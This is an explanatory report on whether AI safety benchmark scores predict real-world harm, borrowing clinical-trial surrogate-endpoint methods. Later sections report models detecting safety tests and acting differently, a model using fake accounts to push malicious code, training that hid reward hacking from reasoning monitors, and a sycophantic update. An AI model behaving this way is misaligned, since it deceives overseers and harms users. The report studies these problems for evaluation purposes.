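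Both methods depend on comparing people who have the same value of the proxy, but the treatment has influenced who those people are. Random assignment makes the two full groups alike, but not these subgroups. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) note in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that the proportion explained has proved difficult to estimate, and that the causal methods for estimating it rest on untestable assumptions.

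### Why correlation between individuals is not enough

A proxy can predict what happens to patients without predicting how much a treatment helps them, as breast cancer trials show. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon finds no cancer left. In 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumour had disappeared relapsed, had other cancer events or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across the same trials, a treatment's effect on tumour clearance accounted for only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events.

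Buyse and colleagues explain how both findings can be true. Patients who start at lower risk, for instance because their cancer has spread less, tend to do better on both measures, so the two can be correlated even if clearing the tumour does nothing to help them. Researchers can adjust only for the differences between patients that they know about. Similarly, chatbot users who receive harmful answers may come to more harm mainly because they were already in more danger beforehand.

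Doctors may also respond to the proxy. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours have not disappeared, those patients may live longer as a result, and a drug that cleared fewer tumours can lead to the same overall survival as one that cleared more. A similar problem arises when an AI company sends flagged conversations to human reviewers, because a model update that halves the number of flags also halves how often a person steps in.

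### Comparing effects across many trials

The way around this is to compare treatments instead of patients. For each of several randomised trials, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome. They then check how well the first predicts the second. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues developed the standard version of this method in 2000. Its main result is the trial-level R²:

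R² = 1 − (variation in outcome effects that the proxy leaves unexplained ÷ total variation in outcome effects)

An R² of 1 means the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the outcome perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't predict it at all. The correlation of 0.69 between late-stage cancer and deaths in screening trials corresponds to an R² of about 0.48, so stage accounted for just under half the variation.

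Here is how the calculation would work for four invented safeguards, each with its own randomised trial.

| Safeguard | Fall in harmful answers | Fall in harm | Fall in harm predicted by the best line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 7% |
| C | 60% | 8% | 11% |
| D | 80% | 16% | 15% |

The best-fitting straight line through these results predicts a fall in harm equal to one-fifth of the fall in harmful answers, minus one percentage point. The squared gaps between the actual falls in harm and the line's predictions add up to 20. The squared gaps between the actual falls and their average, 9%, add up to 100. R² is therefore 1 − 20/100, or 0.80.

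That sounds high, but there is no natural pass mark. Weir and Taylor mention that Germany's health technology institute, IQWiG, uses fixed cut-offs, and suggest that the right level also depends on context. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes a deeper problem with predicting the outcome from an imperfect proxy, which is that some error remains however many people take part in the trial. A researcher who measures the outcome directly can make the estimate as precise as they like by enlarging the trial.

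The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed in 2006, is more useful for making decisions. It is the smallest effect on the proxy that would let a researcher predict, with reasonable confidence, some benefit on the outcome. To find it, the researcher calculates a 95% prediction interval around the line, the range where a new trial's result should fall 95 times in 100. The threshold is the point where that range stops including zero.

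With the four trials in the table, no safeguard could reach the threshold. Even one that eliminated every harmful answer would have a predicted effect between 2.5% more harm and 40.5% less. If there had been 12 trials, with each of the four results occurring three times, R² would still be 0.80, but the threshold would be a 34% fall in harmful answers. A company with a new safeguard of the same kind could then treat a 50% fall as good evidence of some benefit, and a 20% fall as inconclusive.

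Some proxies do well by this standard. In eight trials of drugs for early HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, the effect on survival without a relapse predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85, after the researchers left out one outlying trial. Using this proxy saves a lot of time, because it takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die.

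### How HIV viral load earned trust

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, is one of the best-known proxies to replace a health outcome in drug approval. Regulators once required trials that counted deaths or disease progression before fully approving an HIV drug. By the late 1990s, drug combinations worked so well that few patients in a trial fell ill, and such trials were becoming impractical.

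FDA's *Antiretroviral Drugs Using Plasma HIV RNA Measurements* (2002) describes how scientists from drug companies, universities and government then pooled trials that had recorded both viral load and illness, covering more than 5,000 patients. Patients whose viral load fell after they started treatment were less likely to get sicker or die. This held in early and late stages of the disease, for different combinations of drugs, and whether or not patients had taken HIV drugs before. In July 1997 an advisory committee agreed that viral load could support full approval.

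Viral load also had a good causal argument behind it, since the virus causes the disease, but it was still an imperfect proxy. In 16 trials of an early class of HIV drugs, each tenfold fall in viral load by week 24 was associated with a 51% lower rate of AIDS or death. However, the same difference in viral load between two treatments could correspond to a larger or smaller difference in illness.

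The FDA therefore combined the proxy with other checks. A fall in viral load over about 24 weeks could support only an early, conditional approval, while full approval required suppression of the virus for at least 48 weeks. The committee also wanted consistent changes in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Because viral load does not measure side effects, most early approvals of HIV drugs had also relied on safety data from at least 400 to 500 patients who had taken the drug for around six months. An AI company that relies on a benchmark score could likewise check separately for harm that the safeguard itself might cause.

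### When a better score comes with more harm

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment makes outcomes worse even though it improves a proxy that is positively correlated with them. An AI safeguard could easily have the same effect.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000 at-risk users. Without a safeguard, 200 of them get a harmful answer and have a 2% risk of coming to harm. The other 800 have a 0.5% risk. The company then adds a safeguard that refuses 160 of the 200, so only 40 users still get a harmful answer. Of the 160 refused users, 112 stay with the chatbot and have the same 0.5% risk as the original 800. The other 48 take their questions to a worse service, where their risk is 6%.

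| Group | Expected harms without the safeguard | Expected harms with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Get a harmful answer | 200 × 2% = 4.00 | 40 × 2% = 0.80 |
| Never at risk of a harmful answer | 800 × 0.5% = 4.00 | 800 × 0.5% = 4.00 |
| Refused, and stay | – | 112 × 0.5% = 0.56 |
| Refused, and go to a worse service | – | 48 × 6% = 2.88 |
| Total | 8.00 | 8.24 |

Harmful answers fall by 80%, but harms rise from 8 to about 8.2. The safeguard prevents 2.4 harms by removing bad answers, but causes 2.64 through displacement, which is harm that moves to another product, account or method when one route is closed. The company would have trouble noticing this increase. If it counted only harms among people who kept using its chatbot, it would see a fall from 8 to 5.4.

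Every correlation in this example has the expected sign, since users who get harmful answers come to more harm than users who don't, both before and after the company adds the safeguard. The company could use Prentice's criteria to detect the problem if it could measure the harms accurately, but then it would not need the proxy. Under the criteria, users who did not get a harmful answer should face the same risk with or without the safeguard, but here their risk is 0.5% without it and about 0.8% with it.

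Before launch, an evaluator can at least look for reasons to expect the paradox. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. One is whether the treatment could do harm by a route that bypasses the proxy, as it does in the example by driving people away. Another is whether something else could explain why the proxy and the outcome go together. For instance, users in deeper distress may both get worse answers and face more danger.

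VanderWeele also asks whether the people whose proxy the treatment changes are the same people whose outcome depends on the proxy. Suppose a safeguard improves the answers to 100 people who ask bluntly out of curiosity, but worsens the answers to 10 people who hint at real plans. The average answer improves, but the people in danger are worse off. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) finds that the usual criteria, including Prentice's, do not rule the paradox out, because this can happen even if the safeguard affects users only through its answers.

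### What validating an AI benchmark would take

To validate a benchmark as HIV researchers validated viral load, someone would need to measure how much each of several safeguards changed both the benchmark score and harm among users. The harm figures would have to come from randomised comparisons or something nearly as reliable. The safeguards should include some that barely moved the score and some that moved it a lot, because the relationship between score and harm can't be estimated reliably if all the results are nearly identical. OpenAI's October 2025 update provides only one of the two measurements, since the company published the fall in bad answers but no measurement of the effect on users.

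A dozen trials would be a reasonable start, though cancer researchers still disagree about whether stage at diagnosis is a good proxy after more than 40 trials. A company with a single safeguard could run separate comparisons in several countries or products and treat each one as a trial. That would provide more data points but only show whether the benchmark works for that safeguard.

No public dataset appears to contain such pairs for AI safeguards. The largest recent efforts compare tests with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models in the same order. The safety benchmarks often agreed only weakly. One widely used test of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests,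 and companies often report no other bias test when they release a model.

Some of these benchmarks may still be useful despite weak agreement, because "bias" or "refusal" may cover several different things and each benchmark may measure one of them well. But if two tests of the same danger rank models differently, an evaluator can't assume that both measure the same harm. Strong agreement wouldn't prove that they do, because two tests can share the same mistake. Desai and colleagues add that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so evaluators have no trusted test to compare a new one against.

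Reviews of how researchers build benchmarks also raise doubts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks, found recurring weaknesses in what the tests set out to measure, their tasks and their scoring. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, criticizes treating measures such as refusal rates as real-world outcomes, since halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, proposes making developers state what claim a test supports and why the test is valid evidence for it. For a claim that a safeguard protects people, that evidence would have to include a count of people harmed.

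### Why validation can lapse

Even a validated benchmark would need checking again, because a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, uses this idea to connect misleading benchmarks with AI systems that learn to earn rewards without doing what their developers wanted. In both cases, pressure to improve a number can make it a worse measure of what it was supposed to represent.

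A model's score can improve without a matching drop in harm, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company builds 50 versions of a model that all give good answers 90% of the time, tests each on 1,000 conversations and releases the one with the highest score. That version would score about 92% by chance. Training towards the test can make the score even more misleading. If graders give credit for mentioning a crisis line, a model may learn to add the number to every reply and leave the rest of its advice unchanged. The earlier link between score and harm would then no longer apply, because it came from models that mentioned the crisis line as part of a generally better answer.

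Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to any safeguard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* cites analyses in which safety benchmark scores often correlated with the model's general ability. A more capable model may score higher because it understands the test questions better, but it may also give more useful help to someone with bad intentions. A benchmark that predicted harm among older models could therefore predict it poorly among newer, more capable ones.

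DeMets and colleagues warn that a proxy validated for one class of drug may not work for another. For example, across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, the correlation between the effect on tumour shrinkage and the effect on survival was only 0.57. These drugs can have long-term effects that early shrinkage does not capture. Similarly, a benchmark validated on safeguards that change a chatbot's answers would be of little use for judging one that alerts a parent.

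Changes outside the treatment can also weaken a proxy. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease got worse was once an excellent proxy for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials put it at 0.46. Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of effective treatments that patients could receive after their disease had progressed, which made survival depend less on the drug in the trial. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the alternatives available to users. If the worse service in the invented example improved and its users' risk fell from 6% to 3%, the same safeguard with the same score would reduce harms from 8 to 6.8.

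An evaluator who has only an old study and a new benchmark score can still ask how wrong the old relationship between score and harm would have to be before the safeguard did harm. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) develops a formal version of this for clinical trials. The method takes the relationship between proxy and outcome from an earlier trial, alters it in many plausible ways, and calculates how often the new treatment would turn out to be harmful. A simpler calculation works for the invented chatbot. With the other service's risk at 6%, the safeguard increases harm only if 44 or more of the 160 refused users switch to it. If a survey of refused users suggested that about 10 would switch, the company could be fairly comfortable relying on its score, but if the number was closer to 40, it would need to count harms.

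## How well AI safety tests have predicted results outside the test

Nobody appears to have validated an AI safety benchmark against harm. A few studies have compared test results with something outside the test, such as real conversations, novices working in a laboratory or members of the public looking for medical advice. None of them counted injuries or deaths, but they give some idea of how well a score predicts the first step or two between the test and harm.

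### What safety benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, describes several gaps that make it hard to predict results outside the test. It classes 81% of the benchmarks as testing only risks their designers already understood, usually with fixed prompts. Only two tested for dangers nobody had anticipated, and 68% rely on single exchanges instead of longer conversations.

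Another problem is how benchmarks report results. In 79% of them, the main or only result is the share of prompts the model passed or failed. A pass rate gives a rude joke the same weight as instructions for suicide. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels. A pass rate also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request.

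### Weighting failures by how often people ask

The review proposes a simple correction for the last of these problems:

estimated frequency of failure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category. The review applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the review's four results do not match its formula. For violence and extremism, it gives about 1.15 × 10⁻² failures per request, but the formula gives 1.5 × 10⁻³. For sexual content, it gives 1.2 × 10⁻³ instead of 9.0 × 10⁻³. The last column below uses the recalculated figures.

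| Category | Test prompts not refused | Real requests in this category, per million | Estimated failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 7,900 | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 59,300 | about 9,000 |

The errors matter because they reverse the order of the two largest categories. Violence and extremism is the model's worst category on the test, but sexual content should produce about six times as many failures in use because people ask for it far more often. Self-harm produces by far the fewest failures, but a single one could lead to a death, so an evaluator would still have to weigh frequency against severity.

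Weighting by exposure can also change how companies compare. In another example from the review, the researchers tested chatbots on mental health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of answers from both an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model fell below the researchers' standard. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A regulator needs the weighted figure to decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate of substandard answers, which was the same for both models. The researchers say their burden figure does not estimate how many teenagers came to harm.

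Estimating harm also requires knowing how often a failure causes it. The review attempts this for copyright, where the harm is financial. It assumes 3.6 million queries a year, of which about 1% try to get round the model's rules. The model fails on 0.6% of those, 0.2% of the failures end in a legal claim, and the average claim costs $31,591, for a total of about $14,000 a year. The researchers could base the 0.2% on legal records, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a bad answer about suicide leads to an attempt.

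The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on test prompts in the same category. Most of the studies below give reasons to doubt that.

### Asking the same questions in a different format

To predict real use, a score should at least stay about the same when the question format changes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models the same benchmark questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Without the answer options, the models scored 4.8 percentage points higher on a test of social bias and 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because a program picked out the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge scored the open ones. The models themselves were equally safe in both cases, but someone who saw only one of the scores could not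 tell how much the format had affected it.

Gringras's main experiment tested scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model to help it carry out tasks. Six models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. This was probably in part because most copies never received the answer options.

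Individual models differed widely from that average. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company therefore can't adjust a model's published score for its own scaffold by subtracting a standard amount. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Such a score might be nearly useless or very reliable, so it is too uncertain a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

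### Test prompts and 20,000 real conversations

The most direct comparison of test prompts with real traffic concerns Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. Ash has two safeguards. Slingshot trained the conversational model to offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number, when a user seems to be at risk. A separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects signs of suicide or self-harm.

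*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) first tested Ash's conversational model on four published test sets, then audited 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to share their data, half from September 2025 and half from December. An AI judge reviewed each conversation four times and flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinical psychologists reviewed the rest and found a risk in 80. In 77 of those 80, the conversational model had offered crisis resources by itself.

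That left three misses, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote only the letters "SH" in the last message. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but did not give a helpline number. The three misses made up 0.015% of all the conversations, or 0.38% of the 800 the judge flagged. The second figure is fairer to compare with a benchmark score, because every prompt in a suicide test is about suicide, while most real conversations are not.

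The researchers contrast these rates with failure rates of 0.4% to 11.27% on suicide and self-harm prompts, and conclude that the tests made Ash look far less safe than it was in use. But the 11.27% is how often Ash directly answered 30 questions related to suicide, many of which deserve a direct answer, such as how to help a friend who may be suicidal. On the 11 questions that clinicians had rated as high or very high risk, Ash gave a direct answer less than 0.2% of the time. It also failed on only about 0.1% of prompts or fewer in two of the other test sets.

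The largest clear gap is in the remaining test set, where Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of self-harm prompts, but to 10% when the tester followed up by saying the request was for a presentation. People who use a support app because they are in distress probably rarely say that. So the tests overstated Ash's failures mainly where they counted acceptable answers as failures or used tricks that few real users would try.

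The two halves of the study also tested different systems. The researchers ran the benchmarks without the classifier, whereas real users had both layers of protection. The classifier missed 80 risky conversations, and the conversational model failed in 3 of them (3.75%). That rate is well above 0.38%, although these conversations were probably harder than average.

The true failure rate in real use could also be higher than the audit's figure, which the researchers accept is a lower bound. Nobody reviewed the conversations that the AI judge did not flag, and in the December batch the psychologists saw only those it had flagged in at least three of its four readings. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot. The audit checked whether crisis resources appeared on the screen in real conversations, but it did not track what users did next.

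Even with these weaknesses, an audit can find things that a list of prompts would miss. One user had taught Ash a private code where shapes stood for things such as self-harm scars and colours showed how close the user was to acting. Later messages in the code did not trigger the classifier, but the conversational model decoded them and offered crisis resources.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

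Developers also use tests to judge how dangerous a model could be if misused. AI models do very well on biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help a novice make a biological weapon. Two studies published in 2026 measured how much AI helps novices by comparing those who had AI with those who had only the internet. The studies' results differed, but differences between the models are unlikely to be the reason, because both studies mainly used models from mid-2025 or earlier.

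In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and 17% with the internet and AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

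The laboratory trial was larger and had a less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that imitate the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

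The interval is so wide that the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters, leaving it unchanged, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its result is not evidence that AI gives novices no help.

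The AI group got further, with a larger share succeeding at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. For example, 69% completed the task of growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just small enough that chance could explain it. When the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone who completes most of the steps in eight weeks might complete the rest with more time.

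The studies suggest that computer-based tests overstated how much these models would help someone in a laboratory. The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, 2.62, is below the 3.4-fold rise in accuracy on the computer-based problems. But the uncertainty in the two estimates overlaps, and the tasks were different. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

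The trial ended in August 2025, so its results aren't evidence that the much more capable models available in late 2026 are safe. It also used models with their safety classifiers switched off, so it didn't test whether those classifiers work.

### Good medical answers that did not help patients

The biology tests implied more danger than there was in reality, and medical tests can similarly imply more benefit. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported a randomised trial with 1,298 people. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, then had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and the others used any source they liked.

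When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without the models. A developer who tested only the models would have expected a large benefit that did not appear.

The researchers also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, but those results did not predict the failures either. This is a concern for evaluations that rely on simulated users, such as Transluce's study of how chatbots respond to people in mental distress. A simulated user may describe symptoms more completely, or follow advice more faithfully, than a worried person would.

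The trial is limited because its participants were acting out a problem instead of suffering from one, and because the models it used, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing information. But Zhang and colleagues also found that people using later models did worse than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to AI scored 25%.

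### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which do not involve real users. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at this stage, and it decided to go ahead because of the users' reactions. It completed the launch on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong,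 and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

OpenAI's A/B test compared groups of real users, much as a clinical trial compares groups of patients, but it measured thumbs-up ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. These reflect whether people like a model, and people often like being agreed with. The harmful change could therefore improve the figures OpenAI was using to look for problems, much as in the surrogate paradox. The update also added training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which made good user feedback more likely and less informative.

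OpenAI did not publish a count of people harmed during those few days, so the size of the error is unknown. One bad launch also can't show how often tests approve a harmful model, because nobody has published a list of launches that passed the same checks and turned out well. The case does show that a company can compare data from real users and still miss a serious problem if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let expert testers' concerns block a launch even when the figures look good.

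### When a model recognises the test

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models can recognize a test from small inconsistencies in the simulated environment.

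Suspecting a test may not change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the model's score can improve while users see no difference. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real and 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested. If it recognises half of the test cases, the measured rate will be 3%. If a newer version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 1.2%. The developer would report a 60% drop in misbehaviour, but the rate for users would still be 5%.

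In July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, using fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models being more aware of being tested, and the test results alone are consistent with both explanations.

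Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. The researchers advise against dismissing such behaviour because the model thought nobody was real, and their results support this advice. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly decides that real people are simulated could also make that mistake in ordinary use.

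### When training hides the behaviour

The way a developer trains a model can also make a measure meaningless. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers read this text for signs of bad behaviour such as reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that earns credit without doing the task properly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, so anyone monitoring for them would have seen a large apparent improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

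A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, about 11 went unmentioned. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts had therefore roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned had fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, and the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A company runs the same risk if it trains a chatbot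 to avoid triggering the company's safety classifier.

### Why a standard correction would not work

A benchmark's failure rate is not a reliable minimum for real-world risk, because tests err in both directions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* suggests treating it as a minimum and adding a safety margin for what the test leaves out. That would have been wise for OpenAI's sycophantic update and for the medical chatbots, where the tests were too optimistic. But Ash probably failed less often with real users than on the trickiest test prompts, and AI seems to have helped novices less in the laboratory than in on-screen tasks.

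Too large a margin can also do harm, because a company that overestimates the danger may add refusals that drive away people it could have helped, or work on the wrong problem. It would do better to measure the gap for its own product. The company could take a random sample of real conversations of the kind the benchmark covers and score them by the benchmark's rules. Every safeguard should be switched on in both the sample and the test. If failures were three times as common in the sample as in the test, the company could multiply the benchmark's failure rate by three for that product, at least until the model or its users changed.

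## Reading detection figures: lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis in AI safety data

AI companies and online platforms also publish counts of what their safeguards catch, such as accounts banned, posts removed and users referred to the police. These figures come from live products instead of test prompts, but a company can catch more abuse, and catch it sooner, without reducing harm.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the US (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it sent 5,005 (Anthropic, 2026). The company described its method in the earlier period as hash-matching, which recognises copies of known images, and in the later period as hash-matching plus classifiers. The eightfold rise could therefore come from a better detector, more users or more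 abuse, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone.

### Catching abuse earlier

Suppose an abuser uses a chatbot to prepare blackmail. The company detects him on day 40 and closes his account, so he moves to another service and harms his victim on day 60. The company then improves its detector and catches the next such abuser on day 10, but he also moves to another service and harms his victim on day 60. The "warning time" between detection and harm has grown from 20 days to 50, but the earlier detection neither prevented nor delayed the harm.

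This is the equivalent of lead-time bias, where an earlier diagnosis makes patients seem to live longer. The parallel is inferred from how such figures work, not from AI data. Earlier detection could still help if someone used the extra 30 days to warn the victim, or if the abuser gave up when he lost his account. To find out, an evaluator would have to count harmed victims from the same starting day under both detectors, including victims of abusers who had moved elsewhere.

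Companies make claims that depend on this kind of counterfactual. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian influence network that began targeting English speakers in summer 2025. Meta disrupted it in the fourth quarter, "before it had time to build an authentic audience". That may be true, but it assumes that the network would have found an audience if left alone, and that its operators did not start again elsewhere.

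### The proactive rate and prevalence

The best-documented case of a misleading detection figure comes from social media. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines the measure like this:

proactive rate = items Meta found and acted on before any user reported them ÷ all items Meta acted on

Rosen (2021), Facebook's head of integrity, reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the company's proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to more than 97%. But an internal study from the same year, quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, estimated that Facebook might act on as little as 3–5% of hate and about 0.6% of violence and incitement. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied the study before she left.

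Both figures can be right. Suppose users post 100,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 4,000, including 3,880 it found itself. The proactive rate is 97%, but 96,000 messages are still up. The rate has the same flaw as five-year survival, because its denominator includes only the cases somebody detected.

The proactive rate can also change when detection has not improved. Meta gives the example of spammers posting the same malicious link 10 million times. If its systems recognise the link, the rate goes up during the attack and down afterwards. The rate would also rise if users stopped reporting posts. It does not count how many people saw a post before Meta found it. Meta still publishes figures of this type. In 2025 it removed over 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but these figures do not measure how much money people lost.

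Meta instead measures prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples views and has them labelled. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one. Because the sample comes from everything people see, it includes posts that nobody detected or reported.

In November 2020, Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform* (2020) reported a proactive rate of about 95% and a prevalence of 10 to 11 views per 10,000. A year later the proactive rate was only slightly higher, at 97%, but prevalence had halved to about 5 views per 10,000. Rosen credited much of the fall to better AI systems. He also objected to judging Facebook by removals, since it shows many borderline posts to fewer people without deleting them. His objection is fair, because if five posts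 in a hundred get most of the views, a company can prevent most of the exposure by dealing with those five.

Prevalence is still a proxy for harm, because it doesn't measure how seeing a post affects people. A low average can also hide much higher exposure for one minority or one country. Prevalence also depends on the people who label the sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of nudity, violent content and bullying rose on Facebook that quarter largely because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and workflows. An outside audit can't fix these problems. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) notes that the accounting firm EY concluded that Meta's calculations were fairly stated. But a proactive rate is a poor guide to harm even when it is calculated correctly.

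In January 2025, Meta stopped searching proactively for less serious violations and relied more on user reports, which accidentally tested whether its earlier removals had affected what people saw. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported far fewer removals of hateful posts, and small rises in the prevalence of violent content and harassment. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had halved while prevalence was largely unchanged for most problems. Perhaps many of the earlier removals had made little difference. But Meta had also relaxed its hate speech rules, so some posts that once counted towards prevalence no longer did.

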